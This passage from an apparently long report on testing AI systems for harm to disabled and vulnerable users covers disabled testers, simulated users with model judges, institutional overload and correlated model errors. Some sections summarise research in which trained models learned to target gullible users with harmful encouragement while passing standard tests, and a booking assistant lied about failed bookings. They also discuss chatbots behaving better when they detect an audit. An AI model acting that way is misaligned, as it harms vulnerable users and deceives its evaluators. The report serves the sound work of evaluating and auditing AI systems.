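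However, organizations tend to put forward their more confident members. Five of those seven people used speech recognition often or frequently. Among Power and colleagues' 32 participants, 29 had been online for at least seven years, and more than half called themselves advanced or expert users of a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. This mostly experienced group ran into 1,383 problems, and beginners would probably have had more. The team should ask the organization for some members who avoid the technology, and offer to visit them.

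The team should pay testers for their time, as it would any other consultant. Power and colleagues paid £15 an hour, or over £20 in today's money. The team should also cover travel, interpreters and the time of anyone who comes along to help.

Participants should use their own equipment where possible. In a study by Power and colleagues, participants used a laboratory computer with version 10 of the most popular screen reader, which they could adjust to their preferred settings. Their own copies ranged from version 5 to version 11, so a problem that occurred only with version 5 would not have appeared in the laboratory.

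Testers need real tasks with a definite end, such as sending the right document to the right office. An observer should record errors, whether the tester gave up, how long they took, whether they needed help, and any workaround they used. Someone who completes a task by copying every answer into another program to hear it properly may still never use the system again.

Asking people whether the system worked is not enough. According to a summary of *The Effects of "Not Knowing What You Don't Know" on Web Accessibility*, blind participants often couldn't tell whether a task was hard, inaccessible to them or impossible for anyone, and they blamed themselves for 13 per cent of their difficulties. In Mei and colleagues' survey, five of the seven people with aphasia said that speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, but they may have said so because they expected little of it.

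Between 5 and 15 testers is a sensible number if the team wants to find kinds of failure. If a barrier stops one in three people who use the system in a certain way, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of five testers who use it that way will run into it. If it stops one in ten, the chance is only 41 per cent with five testers and 79 per cent with fifteen. These groups are too small to give a useful estimate of how often each failure happens, so the team should write more test cases based on the failures and measure the rate with those.

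### Sessions with the benefits assistant

In the invented city, the team recruits twelve testers through a blind people's association, a stroke group, a Deaf club and a charity for people with learning disabilities. Five of the testers have guardians, and the team invites the guardians too. It explains the session to both the tester and the guardian and asks both to agree, since a guardian's signature doesn't show that the tester wants to be there.

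Each tester gets the same task, which is to find out why a payment has stopped and send what the city needs to restart it. A caseworker then checks the form. Four of the sessions go like this:

| Tester (invented) | What the observer saw | What the chat log showed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind man using a screen reader | Each new sentence interrupted the last one, so he pasted the answer into a text editor | A completed chat |
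| Woman with aphasia who dictates | The microphone switched off while she searched for a word, and she gave up after three attempts | A chat with no question in it |
| Deaf woman whose first language is a sign language | She misread a sentence with two exceptions and sent the wrong form | A completed chat with a correct answer |
| Man with a learning disability, whose guardian typed | The guardian sent his own bank statements | A completed chat, rated "very helpful" |

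The logs would have shown three of these four sessions as successes. A test that only compared the assistant's answers with the correct ones would have missed all the failures, unless it included a question from a guardian.

If each session with a guardian had a 40 per cent chance of ending in a mistake that would cost a payment, five sessions would have a 92 per cent chance of showing at least one such mistake. The team could therefore have found the assistant's worst failure in a few days without any statistics.

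### Cost, burden and timing

The sessions cost little compared with the harm they can prevent. At £25 an hour, twelve two-hour sessions would cost the invented city £600 in tester fees. Guardians, interpreters, travel and staff time might bring the total to several times that, but the assistant causes 400 people with guardians to lose a payment every year.

A dozen people can't represent all disabled people, but a large dataset doesn't solve this problem. Moure and colleagues had more than 11,000 recordings but only ten in the most severe category.

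The burden on testers is a more serious problem. A small conversation group can't help every developer who asks, and its members may get tired of explaining the same barriers to one company after another. Shared recordings reduce this burden. Koenecke and colleagues, Mei and colleagues and *CrisperWhisper* all drew on one archive of aphasic speech, so they could test many systems without asking anyone to repeat an interview. A developer should use such archives for anything a recording can show, and ask people to test only the rest, such as whether they give up. It should also publish the barriers it finds, so the next developer can fix them before inviting testers.

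Developers often ask disabled people for help too late, or only for data. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than a fifth reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists. These collaborators helped collect or label data in 24 papers but helped evaluate the result in only seven. The 30 therapists in their survey wanted to be involved from the start, when researchers decide what problem to solve.

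The invented city could easily make the same mistake by holding its sessions a week before launch. By then the supplier's contract would be signed, and the chat might have no way to ask whose claim a question was about. A better plan is to hold a few sessions with a rough prototype before signing, and to require the supplier in the contract to fix serious barriers before release. The city should also invite some of the testers back to try the repaired version, since a fix that satisfies the developers may not work for the people who reported the problem.

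## Simulating vulnerable users

A person with a guardian can safely try out a benefits assistant on a made-up claim, but a developer can't ethically have someone who is suicidal or delusional use a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse. Sessions with real people also take weeks to arrange, and the supplier may change its model in the meantime. Developers therefore turn to simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile in conversation with the system under test. A second language model, the model judge, usually scores the conversation against a rubric.

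Simulating vulnerable users is quick and cheap. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, and puts the cost of testing one company's model at about $220. How far a developer can trust the result depends on what the judge scoring the chatbot's responses knows about the user and how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

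### Telling the judge who the user is

In the invented city, the advice to send "your last three" bank statements suits people applying for themselves but not guardians. A judge given only the question and answer will mark it correct for both.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety ratings of AI answers change when the rater knows the user's circumstances. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and nobody to turn to. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it.

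Without a user profile, the judge scored the answers at about 5 ("safe"). With a high-vulnerability profile, it scored the same answers at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), so the drop came entirely from adding the profile. With low-vulnerability profiles, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

Real users might mention their circumstances and get better advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge that didn't see the user's profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that ordinary users said they would mention. The two lists were nearly the same, so choosing better facts probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

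The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked the judge against experts. A judge told that someone is poor, ill and alone may mark down even good advice. The study also tested only single questions. But the direction of the gap is plausible, and it was the same for all three models and both subjects.

A chatbot that lacks facts about a user can ask for them before answering, or state whom its advice applies to. Not having the facts may be a fair defence of the chatbot, but it doesn't help the person who follows the advice. The judge should therefore see the whole profile, including what the user kept back, and check whether the chatbot tried to find out.

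### Thirty kinds of user and nine chatbots

The most detailed simulation of vulnerable users so far is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*.

1. The researchers chose five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance.
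2. They paired each vulnerability with six intents. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, offer reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms, approve a risky plan or treat an extreme state of mind as something admirable. This gave 30 profiles.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, or 810 conversations in all. Its instructions were to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure, without asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
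4. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user's model judged that the chatbot had failed.
5. Model judges scored each whole conversation, and each turn separately, from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk.
6. For comparison, the researchers also simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents.

The healthy adult drew significantly less concerning replies, so the intents alone don't explain the failures. Among the conditions, psychosis and mania drew the most concerning replies on average and OCD the least. But these averages leave out important combinations of condition and intent. A user with OCD who wanted a close companion or help with a risky plan drew much more concerning replies than other users with OCD.

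The risk also depended on the chatbot. xAI's Grok models behaved much like the others with simulated users who had OCD, but were far riskier with those who had mania. A developer who had tested Grok only on users with OCD would have missed its worst behaviour.

Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so those exchanges didn't bias its later scores. But the simulated user was instructed to keep pressing for a failure, which may explain part of the increase.

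Another experiment supports the idea that bad replies lead to more bad replies. In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply, rewrote it to be safer and continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the safer version. The average difference was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it did not clearly shrink over the next five turns.

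Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the risk, which seems too strong because a simulated user trying to provoke failures may find more of them than a real person would. The scores are better evidence of which users a chatbot handles badly than of how often it harms anyone. The nine models are also old by now, and newer versions generally did better than their predecessors, except for Grok.

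### What agreement with doctors can support

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges for safety. The correlation between the judge's scores and a doctor's was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 between two doctors' scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A correlation of 0.49 looks poor, but each doctor's rating is itself an imprecise measure of what doctors in general would think. If the doctors' errors are independent, a standard correction estimates how well the judge matches the average view of many doctors:

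0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

The equivalent figure for a single doctor is √0.41, or 0.64, so the judge seems to match the doctors' shared view at least as well as another doctor would. That is good enough for comparing averages over many conversations, such as replies to users with mania and users with depression, but not for deciding whether a single conversation was dangerous.

A developer also can't use the correlation to decide what score is safe enough for release, because it would be the same if the judge scored every reply three points too low. The researchers also chose exchanges from across the whole range of scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a sample of ordinary chats would. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Above all, the doctors rated replies and did not observe what happened to anyone who received them.

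The choice of judge can also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of the nine chatbots, 1.02, when Claude models played the user and judged the result. Its score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 did both jobs, which was still better than any other chatbot's score in the main test. In a separate check, four models each gave their own replies milder scores than other judges did. A developer should use a judge model from a different company than the model being tested.

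Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, cover only suicide risk. Their judge answers up to 35 questions in order, mostly yes or no, about specific failures such as not asking a follow-up question about the risk. Trained clinicians using this rubric had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with one another, and the judge agreed with the clinicians at least as well. This statistic isn't directly comparable with SIM-VAIL's correlations. Unlike a score of 6 out of 10, a rubric of specific questions also shows a developer what to fix.

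Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, running ten models on 809 behaviours in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Each scenario had a teenage and an adult version. The models did slightly better with teenagers overall but worse on some behaviours, such as suggesting small steps that a teenager could try alone, which they were 27 percentage points less likely to do.

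That example needs a retest before anyone relies on it. Each behaviour had only 30 conversations per age group, so 27 points amounts to eight conversations, and the researchers chose the example after looking at hundreds of behaviours. The judge matched the majority view of outside experts in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed. But on four behaviours that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 per cent of the time. When experts disagree that much about whether a reply is harmful, the developer should rewrite the rubric before looking for a better judge.

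### Health bots that withdrew a correct warning

Simulation can find failures that single questions miss. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots: one about hearing in South Africa, one about diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing programme. The simulated users were based on real users' language, money worries and habits, and some played down their symptoms.

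In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan bot correctly treated this as an emergency. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The bot then told her that this could be normal, although she had given it no medical reason to change its answer. A test that stopped after the first answer would have missed this error.

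At first, the Kenyan bot kept to its warning in only two of nine scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After several rounds of repairs, it did so in all nine. Some faults were outside the language model. In one case, the bot warned a new mother about her blood pressure, but the surrounding software closed the session when she replied politely. A developer should therefore run simulations on the complete product as well as the model. SIM-VAIL, by contrast, tested the models without the extra safeguards and memory features that companies may build into their apps.

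The repairs were incomplete. When a parent described signs of meningitis, the repaired South African bot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but it never told the parent to take the child to hospital. Mittal and Mundhra also work for UserTrace, the company behind the method. The team had designed the repairs using the failures it found, so a fairer test would use new scenarios.

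### Why the profile needs the right cues

A system may behave badly only when it picks up signs that the user is vulnerable. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. The users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but the researchers made 2 per cent reward encouragement. Background notes implied that this 2 per cent were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent.

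The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and to give everyone else proper advice. When the researchers showed it two users who differed only in those traits, it treated them in opposite ways. The same happened in a version where the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

The researchers then ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model scored about the same as before training. This makes sense because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm but improved the test scores, which made the scores more misleading.

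Using a model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In another experiment, a booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings. With the judge filtering its training data, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

The experiment is two years old, and all the feedback came from simulated users whose preferences the researchers had chosen. It shows what this kind of training can produce, but doesn't show how any company's product behaves. Later evidence supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o update showed that thumbs-up ratings from real people can help make a widely used model sycophantic, though nobody has shown that it singled out a particular group. Mittal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy, which makes it more plausible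 that some users reward bad advice. SIM-VAIL found that commercial chatbots treat different users differently, but its users also said different things, so the finding isn't evidence of deliberate targeting.

Testers should put the cues into the conversation. If the invented team writes a guardian's profile but the simulated guardian's messages contain no sign of that role, the team has only tested the assistant on an ordinary applicant.

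### How simulated users differ from real ones

Language models are unusually pleasant to talk to, even when they simulate other people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Most simulated users wrote more, made fewer mistakes, gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves than real users did.

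| Who played the user | Words per conversation | Difference from real users in personal disclosure (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – |
| UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages | 90 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2, told only to play a human user | 659 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, with a persona written for the task | 2,102 | 92 |

The detailed persona made disclosure less realistic. A model given a page about a newly diagnosed diabetic tends to bring up everything on the page during the conversation. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, though it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from a collection used to train it.

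Liu and colleagues warn that simulated users can make a chatbot look better than it is. A real person who writes "payment stopped why" gives the chatbot much less information than a simulated user might. In Kempermann and colleagues' second study, five extra facts raised scores by up to one point out of seven for the most vulnerable users, which suggests how large the overstatement could be.

Asking people whether a conversation looks real won't necessarily reveal the problem. The doctors in SIM-VAIL rated 80 per cent of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine, but a set of believable messages can still be far too talkative overall. A developer has to compare the whole set with real messages. Liu and colleagues didn't study vulnerable users specifically, and their real conversations may not reflect how people use chatbots today.

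Stereotypes are harder to measure. A model asked to play a poor single mother may produce a caricature, and the risk is greater when a profile combines several identities. Belli and colleagues therefore left race out of their 100 profiles and didn't show the simulating model the users' names. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the test can't detect whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their names. A developer could check for that afterwards by sending the chatbot the same written messages under different names, without asking a model to act out the users.

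The profiles also reflect the people who wrote them. VERA-MH exists only in English and mostly represents people in the United States. In the Indian screening programme, one model handled English well but repeatedly missed important details in Hindi, such as a user saying that a doctor had told him to rest.

Another limit is that simulated conversations are short. The lawsuits over ChatGPT describe months of conversation, but SIM-VAIL and SIM-UT stopped after ten turns, and even VERA-MH recommends no more than 30.

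A chatbot that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with a real person. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized that it was being audited. That is only mildly reassuring, because a chatbot can detect a test without mentioning it, and more capable models are probably better at spotting one. Long, tidy messages from a supposedly desperate person are an obvious clue. Starting from real conversations, with the users' permission, leaves fewer clues. A developer that can read the model's reasoning should search it for any mention of a test, and treat good behaviour in conversations where one appears as weak evidence.

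### Building a set of profiles

The team in the invented city could build its profiles as follows.

1. **Separate the person from the purpose.** The team lists the people on its panel, then lists what each might want, such as a quick answer, reassurance that a deadline doesn't matter, or help with a form. Six kinds of people and four purposes give 24 profiles. Five conversations for each make 120, which is few enough for staff to read.
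2. **Start from real material.** Old letters, caseworkers' notes and the sessions with disabled testers show how people write and what they leave out. Somebody who knows the group should correct each profile. In SIM-UT, local staff compared the profiles with past conversations and kept asking for changes until the simulated users seemed representative.
3. **Decide what the user reveals, and when.** The table below does this for a guardian. The simulated user should receive only the facts it needs, because it will tend to blurt out the rest. The judge should receive all of them.

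| Fact about the guardian (invented) | When the assistant learns it |
|---|---|
| He wants to know which bank statements to send | In the first message |
| He is applying for a client | Only if the assistant asks whose claim it is |
| He has his own statements on the desk | Never |
| The client has no savings, and the rent is due on Friday | Never |

4. **Plan the difficult moments.** A user left to improvise may thank the assistant and leave. The team can require certain moves at certain turns, such as playing down a problem at turn three, and let the model choose the words. In ImpactBench, repeated conversations differed in whether they covered the planned points 19 per cent of the time without such instructions and 6 per cent with them.
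5. **Add a matched control for every profile.** The control differs in one detail, like the team's paired questions about savings. Some controls should have no problem at all. Otherwise an assistant could pass by sending every user to a caseworker, which would swamp the office.
6. **Compare the messages with real ones.** The team checks length, spelling, politeness and how much users disclose. If real residents write 20 words and the simulated ones write 200, the team should shorten the profile, show the model some real examples or try a model trained on real users' messages.
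7. **Have people check the judge.** Caseworkers read a sample of conversations without seeing the scores. The sample should include conversations that the judge passed, since those are where it could have missed a harm.
8. **Keep some profiles back.** The team repairs the assistant using most of the profiles, then tests the repair on the ones it saved.

If 40 per cent of the simulated guardians end up with the wrong form, the team has found a serious fault. But that figure would match the rate among real guardians only by luck, because the team decided how often the simulated guardians withheld the crucial fact.

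## Testing the institutions and software that depend on the outputs

Simulated conversations test how an assistant's answers affect one person. An institution can be overwhelmed even when every output it receives is harmless, because it has limited time to check, answer or correct them.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

In the invented city, 4,000 people a year lose a payment because of the assistant. Suppose a tenth of them go to the legal-aid office, which can handle 300 such cases a year. It receives 400, so its backlog grows by 100 a year. After three years, 300 people are waiting and a new client waits a year for help. The city's dashboard shows no change, because the assistant's error rate has stayed at 2.00 per cent.

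The office can keep up only if no more than 3,000 people a year lose a payment, which means a rate of 1.50 per cent or less. If the supplier cuts the rate to 1.60 per cent, there are a fifth fewer errors, but the backlog still grows by 20 cases a year. The number of users matters as much as the rate. With 400,000 users and a rate of 1.50 per cent, 600 cases would arrive each year, and the backlog would grow three times as fast as it did before the assistant improved.

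Staying just under the limit isn't enough either, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

time in years = 1 / (cases the office can handle a year − cases that arrive a year)

With 270 cases a year, this comes to about 12 days. With 297, it is four months.

Good advice can cause the same trouble. Suppose the supplier adds a line to every answer telling users to phone the legal-aid office if they are unsure. A model judge would probably give the new answers a higher safety score. But if one in 100 of the 200,000 users phones the office for ten minutes, the calls will take up 333 hours, more than nine weeks of one adviser's time.

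### Accurate bug reports that overwhelmed curl

The curl project has documented an overload of this kind in unusual detail. It maintains free software for transferring data over the internet, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars and televisions. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven people who receive three or four reports of suspected security flaws a week from outsiders.

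Many of the reports in 2025 were false and written with AI, and fewer than one in 20 identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15 to 16 per cent of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), they were "typically accurate and correct". This left the maintainers worse off than before, because they can close a false report but have to patch a real flaw, investigate when it first appeared and publish an advisory.

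About ten reports a day arrived in one week that October, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 2026). A report typically occupies three or four team members for half an hour to three hours each. If a report takes only three hours in total, four a week take 12 hours and seventy take 210, which is 30 hours for each of the seven members, most of whom don't work on curl full time.

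The curl maintainers were harmed first. They refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, a break they announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Afterwards, *What the bliss taught us* (2026) listed the tasks they had gone back to, such as reviewing other people's proposed features, working on neglected code and filling gaps in the documentation. Nobody had counted the earlier loss of this work as a harm, because no single report had caused it.

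Some of the burden then shifted to curl's users. On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but sees no way to avoid it.

Ten days later, 45 reports arrived in a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

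| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner would score 41 out of 45, or 91 per cent, if an evaluator asked whether each report pointed to a real problem. That score is fair, and the fixes improve curl. But the service had called all 45 findings vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had to assess each one as a possible security flaw. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later, and Stenberg suggested that the project might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

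Contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they had seen the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific.

### One administrator for a whole language

Volunteers write and check Wikipedia in more than 340 languages, but some editions have hardly any volunteers. On 12 September 2025, a Wikimedia committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the committee's decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the one active administrator had been finding and deleting machine-generated text, much of it nonsense that could misrepresent the language. About 60,000 Greenlandic speakers lost an encyclopedia in their own language.

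AI was one cause of the closure, but the edition might have closed anyway, since only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Anyone with a translation program could add articles in minutes, and only one person, working in their spare time, was available to check them.

Other small editions may be close to the same limit. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers in four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. An audit in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (42 per cent) as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7 per cent or less in most European editions. The audit doesn't confirm the volunteers' estimate, because editors may have since corrected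 some of the flagged articles, but it suggests that Swahili editors have a larger share of their articles to check than editors of most European editions.

Korean Wikipedia has coped better so far. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an AI translation tool called WikiVault increased the number of articles needing review without adding reviewers. One editor published translations first and planned to check them later. The community set up a list of unreviewed articles and a team to work through it. The Greenlandic administrator had nobody to form a team with, so a tool that left Korean Wikipedia with a backlog could cause an edition like the Greenlandic one to close.

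### Crawlers and invented citations

AI companies can also burden an institution without sending it any text, by using crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to collect training data from its site. Wikimedia stores popular pages in caches near its readers, so delivering them takes few resources, but crawlers also request rarely read pages, which have to come from the main data centres. Bots therefore account for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve, according to a Wikimedia Foundation post quoted by jsr6720 in *robots all the way down*. An estimate of the burden based on page views would have been much too low.

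The limit here was the capacity of the servers and of the staff who maintain them and have to block crawlers before readers notice a slowdown. The Foundation has since signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, which *Mining the commons* says can be read narrowly as cost recovery. A local archive can't negotiate such deals with Microsoft. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed 43 museums, libraries and archives, and 39 reported a recent rise in traffic, which most of them attributed to AI bots.

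Courts and libraries have a different problem, because inventing a citation takes seconds and establishing that it doesn't exist takes much longer. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales criticized a solicitor in a claim against Qatar National Bank because 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges and the bank's lawyers had to spend time on all of them. Later that year, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated that ChatGPT had written about 15 per cent of the library's emailed reference questions, some of which asked for documents that had never existed. Staff may search all afternoon for such a document, much longer than they would need to fetch a real one, while other readers wait.

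### Better models that break programs

Software has no backlog of this kind, but it can depend on details of a model's behaviour that no benchmark measures. A new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips. Suppose a developer tests two versions on the same 1,000 questions:

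| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent, but there are 40 negative flips. The two accuracy figures don't show how many negative flips there are. They would be the same with none, or with as many as 80 if the new version fixed all 100 old errors and made 80 new ones.

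A new error is often worse than an old one because people have learned to work around the old ones. Caseworkers who know that the assistant gets student grants wrong will check those answers themselves. If an update corrects the answers about student grants but introduces errors about widows' pensions, caseworkers will keep checking the grant answers for a while instead of the pension answers.

Software that depends on a model's answers can also break when their format changes, even if every answer is still correct. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether short programs written by GPT-4 would run exactly as the model returned them. The share that ran fell from 52 per cent in March 2023 to 10 per cent in June, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. Those marks help someone reading the code in a chat window,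 but they would break software that ran the answer without removing them.

In the invented city, suppose somebody later changes the payment software so that it looks for the words "nothing missing" in the answers caseworkers paste into files. An update then makes the assistant friendlier, and it writes "you're all set" instead. The software doesn't find the phrase and suspends the payment. A test of the assistant alone would pass because every answer was right.

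A customer can put off an update by staying on the old version, but only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Opus and did so about six months later, in January 2026. Its policy promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to the model fail after that. Six months is probably enough time for a company with engineers to switch, but a charity whose volunteer built its intake form two years ago may not know which model the form uses or that the supplier sent a notice.

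### When several institutions rely on one model

Suppose three agencies, for benefits, housing and pensions, deal with the same 200,000 people, and each wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly refuse the same person is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, which amounts to one or two people. If the agencies all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all three wrongly refuse the same 4,000 people. Each agency's error rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so no agency could detect the difference from its own records.

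*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the example, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.000008, or 2,500. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how the developer had adapted it.

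In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for images, speech and text, and consistently found people whom every available system got wrong. Improvements to one system rarely helped those people.

Choosing a different supplier may give less protection than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This evidence comes from test questions and older models, and nobody seems to have counted how many people have lost benefits, housing and a pension to the same mistake. But the guardian problem looks like a good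 candidate for a shared mistake, since any assistant might assume that the person typing is the person applying.

Shared errors also make checking less reliable. If the legal-aid office uses the same model to review refusal letters, it may well approve incorrect ones.

### Testing before release

Published evaluations seem to report very little of this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which examined what developers and outside evaluators publish, covered seven kinds of impact, including bias, privacy and carbon emissions, but not the workload that a system creates for other institutions. The four tests are fairly simple, and a small team could run them all in a few weeks.

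The first test needs only a spreadsheet. For each institution on the map, the team multiplies the number of outputs by the share that will reach the institution and by the minutes each one takes to handle, then compares the result with the staff's spare hours. The count should include correct outputs, which swamped curl. The team should also repeat the calculation with several times the expected number of users, and again with the extra cases arriving in one month. If the legal-aid office can't handle 400 cases, the city can pay for another adviser, add a way to correct mistakes without a lawyer, or limit the number of users until the error rate falls.

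For software, the team replays a few hundred stored questions through the old and new versions and feeds both sets of answers into a copy of each dependent program. It compares what the programs do, such as whether a payment stops, and ignores harmless differences in wording. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the team should also run the old version twice. If the two old runs differ on 3 per cent of the questions, a 4 per cent difference between versions is mostly noise, although somebody should still read the cases where a payment stopped. The test covers only the programs the team knows about, so the team has to find any undeclared ones during the mapping.

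A third test checks whether the people who are supposed to catch mistakes do so. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. The city could put 40 plausible errors into copies of case files and ask caseworkers to process them at their usual speed. The errors should resemble ones the assistant has made, such as a request for the wrong person's bank statement, because anyone would notice an absurd one. Managers should tell staff in advance that a test is coming sometime that month, keep the test files out of the live payment system, and not use the results to discipline anyone.

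Suppose the caseworkers catch 26 of the 40, or 65 per cent. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent, but it is clearly far from the 99 per cent assumed earlier, at which 10 per cent of answers could be wrong before 1 per cent of caseworkers' clients lost a payment in a year. If caseworkers catch only 65 per cent, the tolerable error rate is about 0.3 per cent:

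10 questions × 0.3% wrong × 35% missed ≈ 1%

A city that had counted on "a human in the loop" would have been wrong about its safety margin by a factor of 35.

Finally, somebody should interview the smallest institution on the map, since it is the most likely to have only one person doing the checking. Useful questions include how many cases that person handles in a normal week, who takes over when they are ill, and what they stopped doing the last time work piled up. The last question matters because staff under pressure tend to keep answering urgent messages and drop everything else, as curl's maintainers did, so the queue can look normal for months. If the person has already stopped visiting clients at home, the office has no spare capacity, even if the spreadsheet shows some.

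## Screening for people known to be at risk

A developer may know that a system harms a particular group without knowing which users belong to it. The invented city's assistant can't treat people with guardians differently unless it has some sign that a guardian is typing. Doctors have a similar problem with drugs that harm only a few patients. One solution, from pharmacogenomics, is to find a marker, such as a gene variant, that predicts whom a drug will harm, and to check for it before prescribing.

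### Abacavir and PREDICT-1

Without screening, 5 to 8 per cent of patients who take the HIV drug abacavir have a hypersensitivity reaction within six weeks (Ma, Lee and Kuo, 2010, *HLA-B\*5701 testing to predict abacavir hypersensitivity*). The symptoms include fever, rash, stomach upsets and breathing trouble, and get worse with continued doses. They clear up quickly once the patient stops taking the drug, but taking it again can be fatal.

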